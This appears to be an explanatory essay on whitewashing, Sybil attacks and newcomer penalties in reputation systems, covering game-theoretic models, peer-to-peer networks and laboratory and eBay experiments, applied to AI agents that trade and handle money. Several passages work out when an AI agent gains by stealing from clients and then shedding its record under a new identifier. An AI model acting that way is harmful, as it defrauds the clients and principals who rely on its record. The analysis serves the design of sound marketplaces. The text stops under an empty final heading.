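# Cheap pseudonyms, whitewashing and copyable identities as limits on AI reputation

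## Why does a reputation bind, and when does a new name undo it?

A reputation is what others believe about an agent, whether a person, a firm or a program, based on its past conduct. It matters most where contracts and courts are slow, costly or absent, because a buyer who cannot inspect the goods can still ask how the seller treated earlier buyers. Online marketplaces use software to collect and share this information. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers comment on each other after a trade, and anyone considering a later trade with them can read the comments. But these systems keep records by account name, and a person with a badly rated account may be able to open another within minutes.

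An *identifier* is the name, account or cryptographic key that a public record of conduct is attached to. *Whitewashing* means dropping an identifier with a bad record and returning under a new one. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-Riding and Whitewashing in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, applied the word to people who leave and rejoin a peer-to-peer network, where members' computers serve one another directly, to escape a penalty. Friedman and Resnick (2001) observed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that changing identity offline may take a government's help and cosmetic surgery, while online it takes a few keystrokes. eBay tried to keep the record with the user by carrying over old comments when people changed names through the site, but they could still get a new email address and register again without their record.

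The problem is now pressing for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and can spend or receive money as they do so. According to *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026), the success of Meta's agent Muse suggests that consumers want agents to make purchases for them, though retailers may not want agents on their sites. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes a market in which agents also sell services, hire other agents, manage funds and collect ratings, and it identifies three technical standards that support this market. x402, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data or computation over the web. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, gives an agent a public identifier to which clients can attach feedback. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. None of these standards necessarily reveals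 the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who can answer for what it does. The agent's owner can also copy it, because it is software, and this creates problems that don't arise with human traders.

### Information and motive

Reputation tells others what an agent is like and gives the agent a reason to behave. Consider a courier who is slow because the van is old, and another who steals parcels whenever theft pays. Customers can use the slow courier's record to choose someone else, but the threat of a bad rating won't make the van go faster. The same threat can deter the thief. Friedman and Resnick analyze only this deterrent effect, and most of the harm from cheap pseudonyms comes from weakening it. If the slow courier takes a new name, customers suffer some late deliveries before they learn that the courier is slow. If the thief knows beforehand that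 a new name will be available, the threat stops working even before the thief changes names.

Self-interest alone can give people a reason to deal honestly. Adam Smith made this argument in the eighteenth century, in the Online Library of Liberty's *Lectures On Jurisprudence* (2017). Smith argued that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day would lose more by even appearing to cheat than the dealer could gain by cheating a neighbour. He thought people who seldom deal with one another are readier to cheat. His example was ambassadors, because nations negotiate only two or three times in a century and may gain more from one fraud than they lose by a bad character. Smith also used gambling debts to show that reputation can work without legal enforcement. The law offered no redress for sums above five pounds, but gamblers still paid them punctually because nobody would play with a person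 who had lost credit.

### The deterrence condition

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives an exact condition for when reputation keeps a firm honest. In its model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy and have no court to turn to, but they talk to one another freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. The firm will still cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest production, because it then has no extra profit to lose. It keeps its promise only when it earns a continuing premium whose value, discounted to the present, exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

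Their argument assumes that consumers know which firm is which, and a footnote adds that a firm driven out for cheating cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Without that footnote, the cheat no longer loses the premium for good. It loses the price of a new name, plus whatever income it forgoes while it builds a new record. Reputation then deters cheating when

G ≤ c + d(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

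where G is the one-time gain from cheating, c is the price of a new name, d is the shortfall in income per period under the new name, and T is the number of periods before the agent earns as much as it would have done under the old one. The discount factor δ is the value to the agent today of one unit of income next period.

In this example, a new name is free and the shortfall is 10 per period, starting in the period after the agent cheats. The table shows the largest gain for which reputation still deters cheating, for a patient agent and an impatient one.

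| Length of the shortfall | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 9.5 | 5 |
| Five periods | about 43 | about 9.7 |
| Twenty periods | about 122 | about 10 |
| For ever | 190 | 10 |

The bottom row is Klein and Leffler's case, in which the cheat can never come back. For the patient agent, a free name that takes five periods to establish cuts the deterrent from 190 to 43, and one that takes a single period cuts it to 9.5. For the impatient agent, the deterrent is almost the same whether coming back takes five periods or is impossible, so making a new name slower to establish does little to restrain it. A higher price for the name would deter it more, because it must pay before it can trade again.

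The gain from cheating also grows as an agent builds its reputation, because clients entrust more money to a well-rated agent and it can steal more. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, a better reputation therefore raises both sides of the condition, the income at risk and the amount the agent could steal. Suppose, again as an illustration with δ at 0.95, that an agent handles 100 of its clients' money each period, earns 10 in fees, and could steal 60. Theft brings in 50 more than one honest period. If a new name costs 10 and attracts no business for five periods, the thief loses about 53, made up of 43 in fees and 10 for the name, so honesty is more profitable. If the agent's reputation then doubles its volume, the net gain from theft rises to 100 and the lost fees to about 86. The new name still costs 10, so the thief loses only about 96, and theft becomes more profitable.

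That result assumes that a large business takes no longer to rebuild than a small one. If a larger business takes longer, the incentive to stay honest may grow with reputation. Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which the temptation to cheat rises as the record improves. This doesn't show that highly rated agents will cheat, but it is enough to weaken the common advice to trust whoever has the best score with the largest sums.

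### What the argument needs

A reputation binds an agent only if the agent has a lasting identifier, others can observe its conduct, there is future business worth having, and the agent cares about that future. Any of these conditions can fail even when the others hold.

Cheating goes unobserved more often than a list of ratings suggests. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) describes a file-sharing user who has a file but ignores requests for it; whoever asked cannot tell which users refused. If others catch only one cheat in four, the expected loss in the illustration falls from 43 to about 11. The prospect of future business restrains no one in a market with no premium to lose, and it fails to restrain Smith's ambassadors because they so rarely negotiate again. The last requirement fails when an agent is about to leave. Friedman and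 Resnick avoid this problem by assuming that players do not know in advance when they will exit, since a player who knew could cheat just before leaving. They also allow for a few malicious players who like to see others suffer and are not deterred by lost income.

Easily replaced names directly remove only one of the things reputation depends on, the lasting identifier. Observers may still see everything, the market may still be lucrative, and the agent may still be patient. The old record stays accurate and public, but it is attached to a name that nobody uses any more. Friedman and Resnick retell a press report from 1998 about a woman who won sympathy in an online group for people with eating disorders by inventing an illness and an abusive boyfriend. The members found her out and drove her away. She then turned up in other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which also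 found her out and banished her. She was last heard from telling yet another group that she was dying of AIDS. Members had detected and punished her deception, as a reputation system requires, but her record did not follow her to new groups.

### Four acts that look alike

Three other tactics are closely related to whitewashing. In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many identifiers that pass as independent, for example to praise itself. An agent may also build a good reputation in order to exploit it, or buy one from somebody else.

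| Act | Identifiers | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Whitewashing | One after another | True, but left behind |
| Sybil attack | Many at once | False, because the agent supplied its own praise |
| Cashing in a good name | One | True until the agent cheats |
| Buying another's name | One, with a new owner | True of the seller only |

The literature does not always distinguish these attacks. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat whitewashing and Sybil attacks as separate threats, alongside careless or dishonest feedback. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, put Sybil attacks under self-promotion but discuss agents that first behave well and then cheat as a form of whitewashing. The overlap is partly justified because attackers combine the methods. According to the survey, an agent that fakes praise for itself while it cheats can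 cheat for longer before its score collapses.

The remedies still differ. A fee for each new name makes a whitewasher pay at every return and a Sybil attacker pay for every fake supporter, but an agent that plans to exploit one good reputation and then leave never pays it. Feldman and colleagues call such agents traitors, and simulated their effect on a network whose members keep long histories of one another. Cooperation thrived for 600 rounds, until one cooperative player began using its good record to exploit the others. Other players noticed and imitated it, and cooperation eventually collapsed, although no traitor had needed a new name. When members relied on recent conduct instead, they detected traitors quickly and cooperation stayed high. This remedy works equally well against a thief who takes over an honest member's account, because the account's behaviour changes just as suddenly.

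Allowing names to be sold can make reputations less informative but strengthen the incentive to behave well. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In one, skilled sellers pass their names on to less skilled ones, so customers learn less from a good record, though still something. In the other, an owner who can sell the name privately on retirement has a reason to keep it clean until then.

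### Why newcomers pay

The shortfall d in the deterrence condition comes from the *newcomer penalty*, also called paying dues, which is the worse treatment people give an identifier without a record. On eBay, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods but post them to an established buyer at once, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate. Friedman and Resnick describe such dues as an entry fee that arises from the players' own behaviour, without anyone setting or collecting it.

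People may penalise newcomers without being prejudiced against them, because they cannot tell an honest stranger from a whitewasher and must treat both alike. This limits how harshly they can punish a known cheat. An agent with a ruined record can always take a new name, and it will do so once the better treatment it would get outweighs the money and effort of switching. The problem is easy to see in a system that counts only complaints, where, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, a newcomer has the same score as a participant with years of good conduct. But if most of an agent's standing survives a scandal, it loses less by keeping the damaged name than by starting again. For that reason, Gatta and colleagues find that a forced restart disciplines a well-established agent more than a loss of points does.

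Where anyone can freely take a new name, reputations bind more strongly only if people treat all newcomers worse, including those who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick report what this did to an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies, after a girl who said she was 15 had deceived them for months. Many parents stopped posting. Members agreed to provide information so that a coordinator could verify that they were such parents, and the suspicion put off some of the newcomers the group existed to help. Treating newcomers worse also gives established names a resale value, since a buyer avoids that treatment. Everyone would be better off trusting strangers until they misbehaved, but Friedman and Resnick prove that, with free names and occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than putting newcomers at a disadvantage.

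## How much cooperation survives when new names are free?

The size of that disadvantage depends mainly on how quickly people enter and leave the market. Friedman and Resnick calculate the disadvantage and how much the group loses from it, using a model simple enough to check by hand.

### The game

M players take part in each period. At the end of the period, a share α of them leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average. The system pairs players at random, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gets a higher payoff by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both cheat. The table gives a player's own payoff.

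| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 2, so each defection lowers the group's total by 1. The average payoff is 1 if everyone cooperates, and it falls by the share of players who defect. Everyone can see what each identifier has done and to whom. But before each period, players can change identifiers for free, and those who do look the same as new arrivals.

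If players have to keep their names, the others can punish an offender without punishing anyone else. Everyone cooperates, except with a player who broke this rule in the previous period. An offender gains 1 immediately. With probability 1 − α it is still in the game next period, when its partner defects and its payoff is −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Cheating brings no expected gain as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, which holds if no more than half the players leave each period. Mistakes do little damage, because each punishment lasts one period and falls on one player. If players make the wrong move by accident with a small probability ε, the average payoff still exceeds 1 − 2ε.

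This rule fails immediately when names are free. The offender returns as a newcomer, meets a partner who cooperates, and cheats again, earning 2 in every period while honest players earn at most 1.

Players could instead punish everybody by all defecting forever after a single defection by anyone. A new name gives no protection against that, and if nobody makes mistakes, the threat is enough to keep everyone cooperating. But one mistake ends cooperation permanently. For example, if each of 1,000 players makes a mistake once in 1,000 moves, the chance of getting through a period without one is about 37%. With 10,000 players it is about 1 in 22,000. Players could go back to cooperating after a fixed number of periods, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, so a new punishment would begin as soon as the last one ended. Friedman and Resnick add that if one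 malicious act could bring down a social order, somebody would probably do it for fun.

### Charging dues

The alternative is to reward good records, since players can shed bad ones by changing names. Under the *paying your dues* strategy, two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two veterans in good standing. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects, which gives the veteran 2 and the newcomer −1. The rule allows this defection, so it doesn't hurt the veteran's standing. If a player breaks the rule, every partner defects against the old name, so the player does better to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

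Veterans need to charge dues only often enough to make cheating unprofitable, and a random signal that everyone sees determines the periods in which they do so. Let q be the probability that they charge. A veteran who cheats gains 1, and with probability 1 − α plays again next period as a newcomer. Its partner is then a veteran with probability 1 − α, in which case dues cost it 2. With probability α its partner is another newcomer, and it loses 1, because as a veteran it could have collected dues from that newcomer. In a very large population where mistakes are very rare, cheating doesn't pay if

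1 ≤ (1 − α) q [2(1 − α) + α]

The smallest q that satisfies this is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. In any period a share α(1 − α) of the players are veterans facing a newcomer, and a fraction q of them defect. Multiplying the two gives α/(2 − α) defections per player, so the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α).

If a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans must charge dues about 58% of the time and the average payoff is about 0.947. The table uses the same formulas to add two other turnover rates and separate newcomers from veterans.

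| Turnover α | Average stay | Dues charged | Newcomer's first period | Veteran's average period | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 51% | −0.005 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 58% | −0.05 | 1.06 | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 5 periods | 69% | −0.11 | 1.14 | 0.889 |

Over a whole stay, the average player loses 1/(2 − α), roughly half the value of one cooperative deal, and this loss hardly changes from row to row. The loss per period rises with turnover because players with shorter stays spread the same loss over fewer periods. At α = 0.1, a veteran earns 1.11 more per period than a newcomer, which is exactly what the deterrence condition requires. A player who cheats and takes a new name gets the name for free but earns 1.11 less for one period. The 0.9 chance of still being there replaces the discount factor, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, equal to the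 gain from cheating.

A newcomer's payoff in the first period is slightly negative. People who expect to stay will accept that, but someone who wants to trade only once would do better not to join. The model leaves out the loss of these one-time traders because it holds the number of arrivals fixed however high the dues are.

### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick define the *stable value* of the game as the best average payoff that any equilibrium can sustain in a large population with rare mistakes. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player can gain by abandoning alone. With fixed names, the stable value is 1. With free names and turnover α below 0.3, they prove that it is exactly 1 − α/(2 − α), the payoff from charging dues. At 10% turnover, free names therefore sustain about 95% of the payoff possible with fixed names. The paper also cites an earlier result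 of Friedman's that the stable value of the same dilemma is 0 when players are wholly anonymous.

The proof rests on two ideas. The first is that veterans must, on average, do enough better than newcomers to stop players from cheating and coming back under new names. The second is that collective punishment loses its force in a large population with regular mistakes. It could otherwise deter cheating without a gap between veterans and newcomers, because a cheat's next identifier would suffer along with everyone else's. Suppose players demand higher dues after a period with many defections. One more defection barely changes the total, so a cheat can expect almost the same treatment next period as if it had cooperated. A rule could attach drastic consequences to defections by certain players, but Friedman and Resnick show that these players can be only a small fraction of the newcomers.

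The other idea is that the group loses least when the gap is created by veterans defecting against cooperating newcomers. In each such defection, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, which opens a difference of 3 while the group loses only 1. Defections among veterans, or by newcomers against veterans, narrow the gap. So in any equilibrium that does about as well as charging dues, almost all defections must be by veterans against newcomers.

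For the same reason, Friedman and Resnick find low-stakes starts less efficient than dues. When newcomers have to prove themselves on small jobs, the value of the larger jobs they could have done is lost, though this looks kinder than exploiting them. In the game, a veteran and a newcomer who forgo a deal lose 1 each. Making newcomers lose 2 through forgone deals therefore lowers the group's total payoff by 4, while making them lose 2 through dues lowers it by 1. A new seller's lower price wastes little because it is close to a pure transfer to the buyer. Low-stakes starts make more sense in the models of lasting partnerships that Friedman and Resnick cite, where a break-up sends both partners back to the beginning and neither is a veteran who could collect dues.

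The dues fall almost entirely on innocent people. The threat of dues stops veterans from cheating on purpose, so the only people who face them are real newcomers and the few veterans who made a mistake. With 1,000 players, 10% turnover and one error in 1,000 moves, about 100 real newcomers arrive each period, along with roughly one veteran starting again after an error. If the group could identify that veteran and impose dues on nobody else, it would avoid nearly all of the loss. Charging an entry fee or limiting each person to one name would avoid the defections.

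Turnover can also be too high for dues to work. Above α of about 0.38, the formula for q gives a probability greater than 1, so even charging every newcomer for one period would not deter cheating. Above one half, cooperation fails even with permanent names, because too few players stay long enough for the future to matter. A market where most participants come for a single job would exceed both limits. AI agents could create such a market if their principals start them for one task and then delete them, and nothing ties the agents to the principals.

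### Free riders on file-sharing networks

Peer-to-peer networks gave researchers a practical reason to study the problem. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, by Feldman and Chuang, cites measurements of the file-sharing network Gnutella in which about 70% of users shared no files in 2000 and 85% shared none in 2005. Penalizing low contributors can help, but it also gives them a reason to change names. *An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, by Yang and Zhang, examined a network that an academic team built and ran. It found that incentive policies were generally effective but also led the more selfish users to whitewash their accounts.

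Users can exploit kindness to newcomers even without changing their names. BitTorrent users occasionally upload to peers who have given them nothing, which lets newcomers get started. In *Game theory in peer-to-peer networks*, Typpi describes BitThief, a modified program that never announces the pieces of a file it has. Other users take it for a newcomer, so it can download whole files without contributing anything.

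*Free-Riding and Whitewashing in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, by Feldman and colleagues, models users whose private levels of generosity differ. A user contributes if their generosity exceeds the current burden of contributing, which is the inverse of the share of users who contribute. Each person who stops contributing therefore raises the burden for the rest, which can lead others to stop too. Suppose, as an illustration, that generosity is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, in units of the burden when everyone contributes. With a maximum of 5, about 72% of users can go on contributing, and with a maximum of 4, half can. Below 4, no level of contribution is sustainable, and the network collapses.

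Networks can reduce free-riding by giving free riders worse service or shutting some of them out. When identities are free, the penalty has to fall on all newcomers, but Feldman and colleagues find that this seriously harms performance only when turnover is high. The result fits the table above, although their model is different. It may be less reassuring than it sounds, because Feldman and colleagues note in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* that users of such networks may stay connected for only minutes on average. However, the relevant measure is how many exchanges a user completes under one name, and a short session can still contain many.

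### When the record is cruder

The loss can be much larger if the record shows that a player refused to help but not whom it refused. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, study a population in which successful strategies spread. In each pairing, one player can help the other, and the helper loses less than the other gains. Discriminators help players whose last recorded act was to help, and help strangers with probability p. The other players are whitewashers, who never help and always appear as strangers.

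If half the players start with a good record, the discriminators can win only when p is below one half, and often it must be lower still. For example, if helping adds 5 to the recipient's payoff and takes 1 from the helper's, records are always visible, and 90% of the population are discriminators, their formula shows that discriminators win when p is below about 38% in a game that lasts two rounds on average, and below about 18% in one that lasts a hundred. More rounds favour the whitewashers, but with permanent names they would hurt defectors, because their bad records would stay with them.

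Once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is p, the probability of helping a stranger, times the payoff from full cooperation. A community that helps strangers 38% of the time loses 62% of the possible benefit, while one that uses dues loses about 5% at 10% turnover. This is largely because a discriminator who refuses a stranger gets a bad record, and other discriminators then refuse to help them. Under Friedman and Resnick's dues rule, veterans who defect against newcomers keep their good standing because everyone can see that the rule allowed it. The threshold of one half for p depends on the starting records. If everyone starts with a good record, discriminators can sometimes win with a higher p, but if everyone starts with a bad one, they always lose.

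Gupta and Singh (2013), in *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network*, reach a similarly harsh result with a different method. They score reputation from 0 to 1 and let the chance of receiving service rise with the score. When the average reputation is 0.5 and identities are free, a cooperative member can do better than a whitewasher only if newcomers start at 0.036 or less. By their formula, a newcomer at that limit receives service on about one request in ten, compared with about seven in ten for an established cooperator. Much of this severity comes from their assumption that the burden of providing a service is almost as large as the benefit of receiving one. Cooperators therefore gain little, and whitewashers must gain even less for cooperation to be the better choice.

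### Treating strangers as strangers have behaved

A fixed policy toward strangers is too harsh when most of them are honest and too generous when most are whitewashers. In *Robust Incentive Techniques*, Feldman and colleagues propose adjusting the policy to experience. Each player divides the number of services strangers have recently provided by the number they have consumed, and helps the next stranger with a probability equal to that ratio, or with certainty if it is above 1. Refusals don't count toward the ratio because users often can't trace them.

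To keep the memory short, the player stores only r and treats it as if it came from a fixed number of past services, ten in the simulations. An r of 1 then represents five services provided and five consumed. When a stranger consumes a service, r falls to 5/6, or about 0.83, and the player rescales the two counts to add up to ten. After five strangers in a row have consumed services without providing any, r is about 0.45, and after ten it is about 0.24. If strangers then provided five services, r would return to about 1.

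Feldman and colleagues tested the policy on a simulated network of 100 players over 1,000 rounds. Each service gave the recipient 7 points and took 1 from the provider, so the average score could reach 6 per round. At the start, a third of the players always helped, a third never helped, and a third decided based on how much others had given relative to what they had taken. Players could switch to strategies that scored better. Those who never helped changed their names after every transaction.

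When the responsive players always helped strangers, cooperation failed completely. Refusing all strangers worked if everybody shared one history, because players could see who had helped others. This policy failed when players knew only how others had treated them personally, since two responsive players would refuse each other at their first meeting and never begin cooperating. Even with a shared history, it failed if nobody in the starting population helped unconditionally. Under shared history, the adaptive policy did as well as refusing all strangers until turnover reached about 10% of the population per transaction. Under private history, it did much better.

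These results are compatible with Friedman and Resnick's bound. The simulations show which strategies spread among 100 players who copy successful players, while the bound concerns how much cooperation can last in a large population when everyone looks for a profitable way to cheat. An adaptive policy avoids the losses from distrusting honest strangers while whitewashers are scarce. But once strangers have behaved well for a while, players trust them again and whitewashing returns to being profitable. Each whitewasher slightly reduces the trust that later strangers receive, and bears almost none of the harm.

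Gupta and Singh object that the adaptive policy is open to collusion, and that members' conduct is a poor guide because they often serve their own group more generously than outsiders. They would set the starting reputation of all newcomers according to the estimated amount of whitewashing. To estimate this, they count arrivals and subtract both the network's growth and the departures of members with good reputations. But over the whole network, growth equals arrivals minus all departures, so their estimate equals the number of badly rated members who left. Some of those members may have come back under new names, and others may have gone for good. Even if none of them had whitewashed, their departures would lower the starting reputation for every newcomer.

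### Assumptions that favour reputation

Friedman and Resnick assume an accurate and complete public history to isolate the effect of name changes. Real records depend on people who may not report what happened. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was warranted, apparently because users feared receiving negative feedback in return. A veteran whose cheating goes unrecorded can keep the old name and avoid the dues imposed on newcomers.

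The model also gives each player one identifier at a time. A player can't keep a respectable name for some partners and a disposable one for others, or use a second name to build a record for the first. The bound therefore measures the harm from whitewashing alone. Feldman and colleagues allow false praise elsewhere in *Robust Incentive Techniques*. When colluders credited one another with services they had never provided, players who trusted the shared history cooperated with them, and the scheme failed at every population size.

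Finally, every player in Friedman and Resnick's model has the same amount to gain from cheating. Friedman and Resnick point out that when these gains differ, even the best single level of dues would drive some players out and fail to stop others from cheating regularly. The model also pairs players at random, which guarantees newcomers a partner. In a real market, established customers may avoid newcomers altogether, leaving newcomers no way to earn a record.

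## What do people do when they can change names?

In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, veterans treat newcomers just badly enough to make whitewashing unprofitable. Real buyers have to find that level of distrust without knowing how many of the newcomers they meet are genuine. If they trust newcomers too much, sellers can profit by changing names.

### A market with erasable ratings

*Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) compared laboratory markets that differed only in what happened to sellers' ratings. The participants, 288 undergraduates at the University of Bonn, each played a buyer or a seller for up to 20 rounds. In every round, the buyer and seller started with 10 points each, and the buyer could send the seller any number of points. The experimenter tripled what the buyer sent, and the seller decided how much to return, so the buyer made a profit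 only if the seller returned more than a third of the tripled amount. Wibral measured trust by the number of points sent, and trustworthiness by the buyer's percentage profit on them.

In two thirds of the sessions, the buyer had to rate the seller as good, neutral or bad after each trade, and later buyers saw the totals and the latest rating. In half of these sessions the ratings were permanent. In the other half, sellers could erase them at no cost before any round and appear as a "new player". The remaining sessions had no ratings. To make the "new player" label ambiguous, Wibral also brought in real newcomers. Each session began with six people, and another buyer and seller joined in rounds 4, 8 and 13. Participants knew that others would join, but not when or how many.

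| Average per round | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points sent, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyer's profit on points sent | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Buyer's earnings | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Seller's earnings | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

When sellers could erase their ratings, buyers refused to trade in 15% of rounds, compared with 8% when ratings were permanent. Sellers kept everything they received in 15.3% of trades, compared with 8.8%. Buyers bore the whole loss, while sellers as a group earned as much as they did with permanent ratings. The option to erase was the only difference between the two markets, so it probably caused the decline, although with eight sessions per market the evidence is not overwhelming. If erasing had no effect, a gap this large would still appear about 9% of the time for trust and between 2% and 6% of the time for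 trustworthiness, depending on the test.

Erasable ratings seem to be better than none, but this result is less secure. Buyers' average profit was more than twice as high with erasable ratings as without ratings, but the probability of such a gap arising by chance was between 5% and 14%, depending on the statistical test. The difference in trust could easily be due to chance. Buyers' average profit in a session also varied widely, from −6% to 81% with erasable ratings and from −19% to 45% without ratings.

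### When sellers erased their ratings

Sellers erased their ratings in 28% of the rounds in which they could, mostly when they stood to gain from it. On average, buyers sent 3.29 points to a seller with one more bad rating than good, 4.88 to a new player, 4.89 to a seller with equal numbers of good and bad ratings, and 6.79 to a seller with one more good rating than bad. Sellers therefore gained from erasing once their bad ratings outnumbered their good ones, and 86% of sellers with one more bad rating than good did it.

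Some sellers seem to have built up a reputation under a name to exploit it later. When a seller's identity lasted two to five rounds, buyers made a profit in the early rounds and a loss in the last. Other sellers cheated in their first round under a name and erased the name immediately. The sellers who changed names most often returned the least.

As a result, the "new player" label became a warning. After the first round, 90% of the sellers who carried it had erased their ratings, and buyers lost an average of 10% on those sellers. Buyers made 40% on genuine newcomers, but these were only a tenth of the group, so buyers lost about 5% on new players overall. They made 52% on sellers with ratings. A buyer who cared only about money should have sent new players nothing. Buyers did become more cautious, sending new players 4.88 points instead of the 7.38 they sent when ratings were permanent,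 but this reduction was too small to deter cheating.

For example, a seller with one extra good rating receives 6.79 points, which become about 20 after tripling. Returning about 10 of them would give the buyer a 52% profit. If the seller instead keeps everything and erases the bad rating, the next buyer sends 1.9 points less, a loss of at most 6 points after tripling. Under the deterrence condition, cheating is therefore profitable if the seller can regain the old standing in one round. The sellers' actual earnings fit this calculation. When ratings could be erased, sellers with more bad ratings than good earned 20.74 points a round, while the others earned 18.39. When ratings were permanent, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

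Wibral repeated the comparison with 96 participants in a simpler game. The buyer chose whether to buy, the seller chose whether to ship, and the record listed what the seller had done. Buyers bought from new sellers 96% of the time when records were permanent and 52% of the time when sellers could erase them. The share of paid orders that sellers shipped fell from 88% to 69%. The original result therefore doesn't depend on buyers' subjective ratings.

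These markets were small and the stakes were low. Participants in the main experiment earned about 12 euros for an hour's play, and nobody had spent years building up a name or depended on one for a living. The computer also assigned sellers to buyers, so buyers couldn't seek out sellers with good records.

### Choosing when to be recognised

Sellers in Wibral's market had only one name at a time. Kamei (2015), in *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, gave players a lasting ID number and, in some versions, let them decide before each interaction whether to show it, so a player could build a good record with some partners and cheat others anonymously, much as someone with a second account can.

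Kamei ran the experiment with 236 participants at the University of Michigan. They played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, and the computer paired them at random in each period. Two cooperators earned 25 points each, and two defectors earned 10 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator 5. After each period there was a 95% chance of another, so a game lasted 20 periods on average. Everyone played five games, each with different people.

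Without identification numbers, players cooperated 33.4% of the time. The table gives the cooperation rate in the other versions.

| Who could see a player's named choices | Number always shown | Hiding it was free | Hiding it cost 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the partner concerned | 61.6% | 29.7% | 67.0% |
| Everyone in the group | 76.0% | 57.4% | 72.9% |

When hiding was free, players hid in 39.5% of interactions if only their partners could see their choices, and in 30.0% if the whole group could. Where hiding was free and only partners could see choices, hidden players cooperated about 5% of the time. Other things being equal, players were more than 50 percentage points less likely to cooperate with a hidden partner than with a named one whose record showed only cooperation. Hiding became less common as players gained experience, but in the last game it was still above 30% when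 only partners could see choices and above 10% when the whole group could.

When records were private and players could hide for free, cooperation was no higher than when everyone was anonymous. Group records preserved more of the benefit of having names, because even if a player hid from one partner, everyone could still see what that player had done under their number with the other two.

A fee of 2 points cut hiding to about 3% of interactions and brought cooperation back to roughly the level reached when players couldn't hide. This is surprising because a hidden player who defected against a cooperator still earned 28 points after paying the fee, compared with 25 for cooperating. Kamei suggests that paying to hide may look more suspicious than hiding for free. Less hiding also gave players more records to act on, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of suspicion.

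Kamei ran only two sessions of each version, so differences between groups of students may have affected the rates. The experiment also had no genuine newcomers, so a hidden partner had always chosen to hide, and players could punish hiding without hurting an innocent stranger. Kamei notes that a charge might discourage some people from joining a real market, but the experiment didn't let anyone stay out.

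### The price of being new on eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured the newcomer penalty in real sales. John Swanson, a vintage postcard dealer and co-author of the paper, had a score of more than 2,000 (positive ratings minus negative ones). He prepared 200 pairs of similar lots and used a random device to choose which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which under one of seven new ones. The two lots went on sale two weeks apart, with the same minimum price, kind of description and level of service. Each account used its own page layout to hide the common owner, and no bidder told the researchers that they had noticed the connection.

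The dealer sold 63% of the lots listed under the established name and 56% of those listed under the new names. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 19%. Some of the premium may have come from loyal customers. People who had previously left the dealer feedback accounted for 24% of the bidding under the old name and 11% under the new ones.

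Whether a newcomer's discount of $1.23 a lot deters cheating depends on how much a seller can steal at once. Suppose a dealer takes $15 for a lot, never sends it, and sells it again. Under a new name, the dealer would have to sell about 12 lots at the discount before losing as much as the theft brought in. That could happen quickly for someone who lists dozens of lots a week, and the discount showed no sign of shrinking while the new accounts gathered up to 17 positive ratings. But a dealer who takes payment for 50 lots and then disappears gains 50 times as much, while the discount on each later sale stays the same. Wibral reports that Jin and Kato observed several eBay sellers of baseball cards build up a reputation and then fail to deliver on many auctions at the same time.

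Resnick and colleagues also tested whether early negative ratings hurt a new seller. They bought lots from three of their own new accounts, left one or two negative comments on each, and then sold 35 more matched pairs. The accounts with negative comments sold 40% of their lots and the others sold 46%, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of this size. The amount buyers would pay didn't measurably differ either. The researchers' best guess is that bidders looked only at the overall score on the listing page, which barely differed between the accounts, and didn't click through to the comments, in which case a seller would have no need to change names to escape them.

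### What happens to damaged accounts

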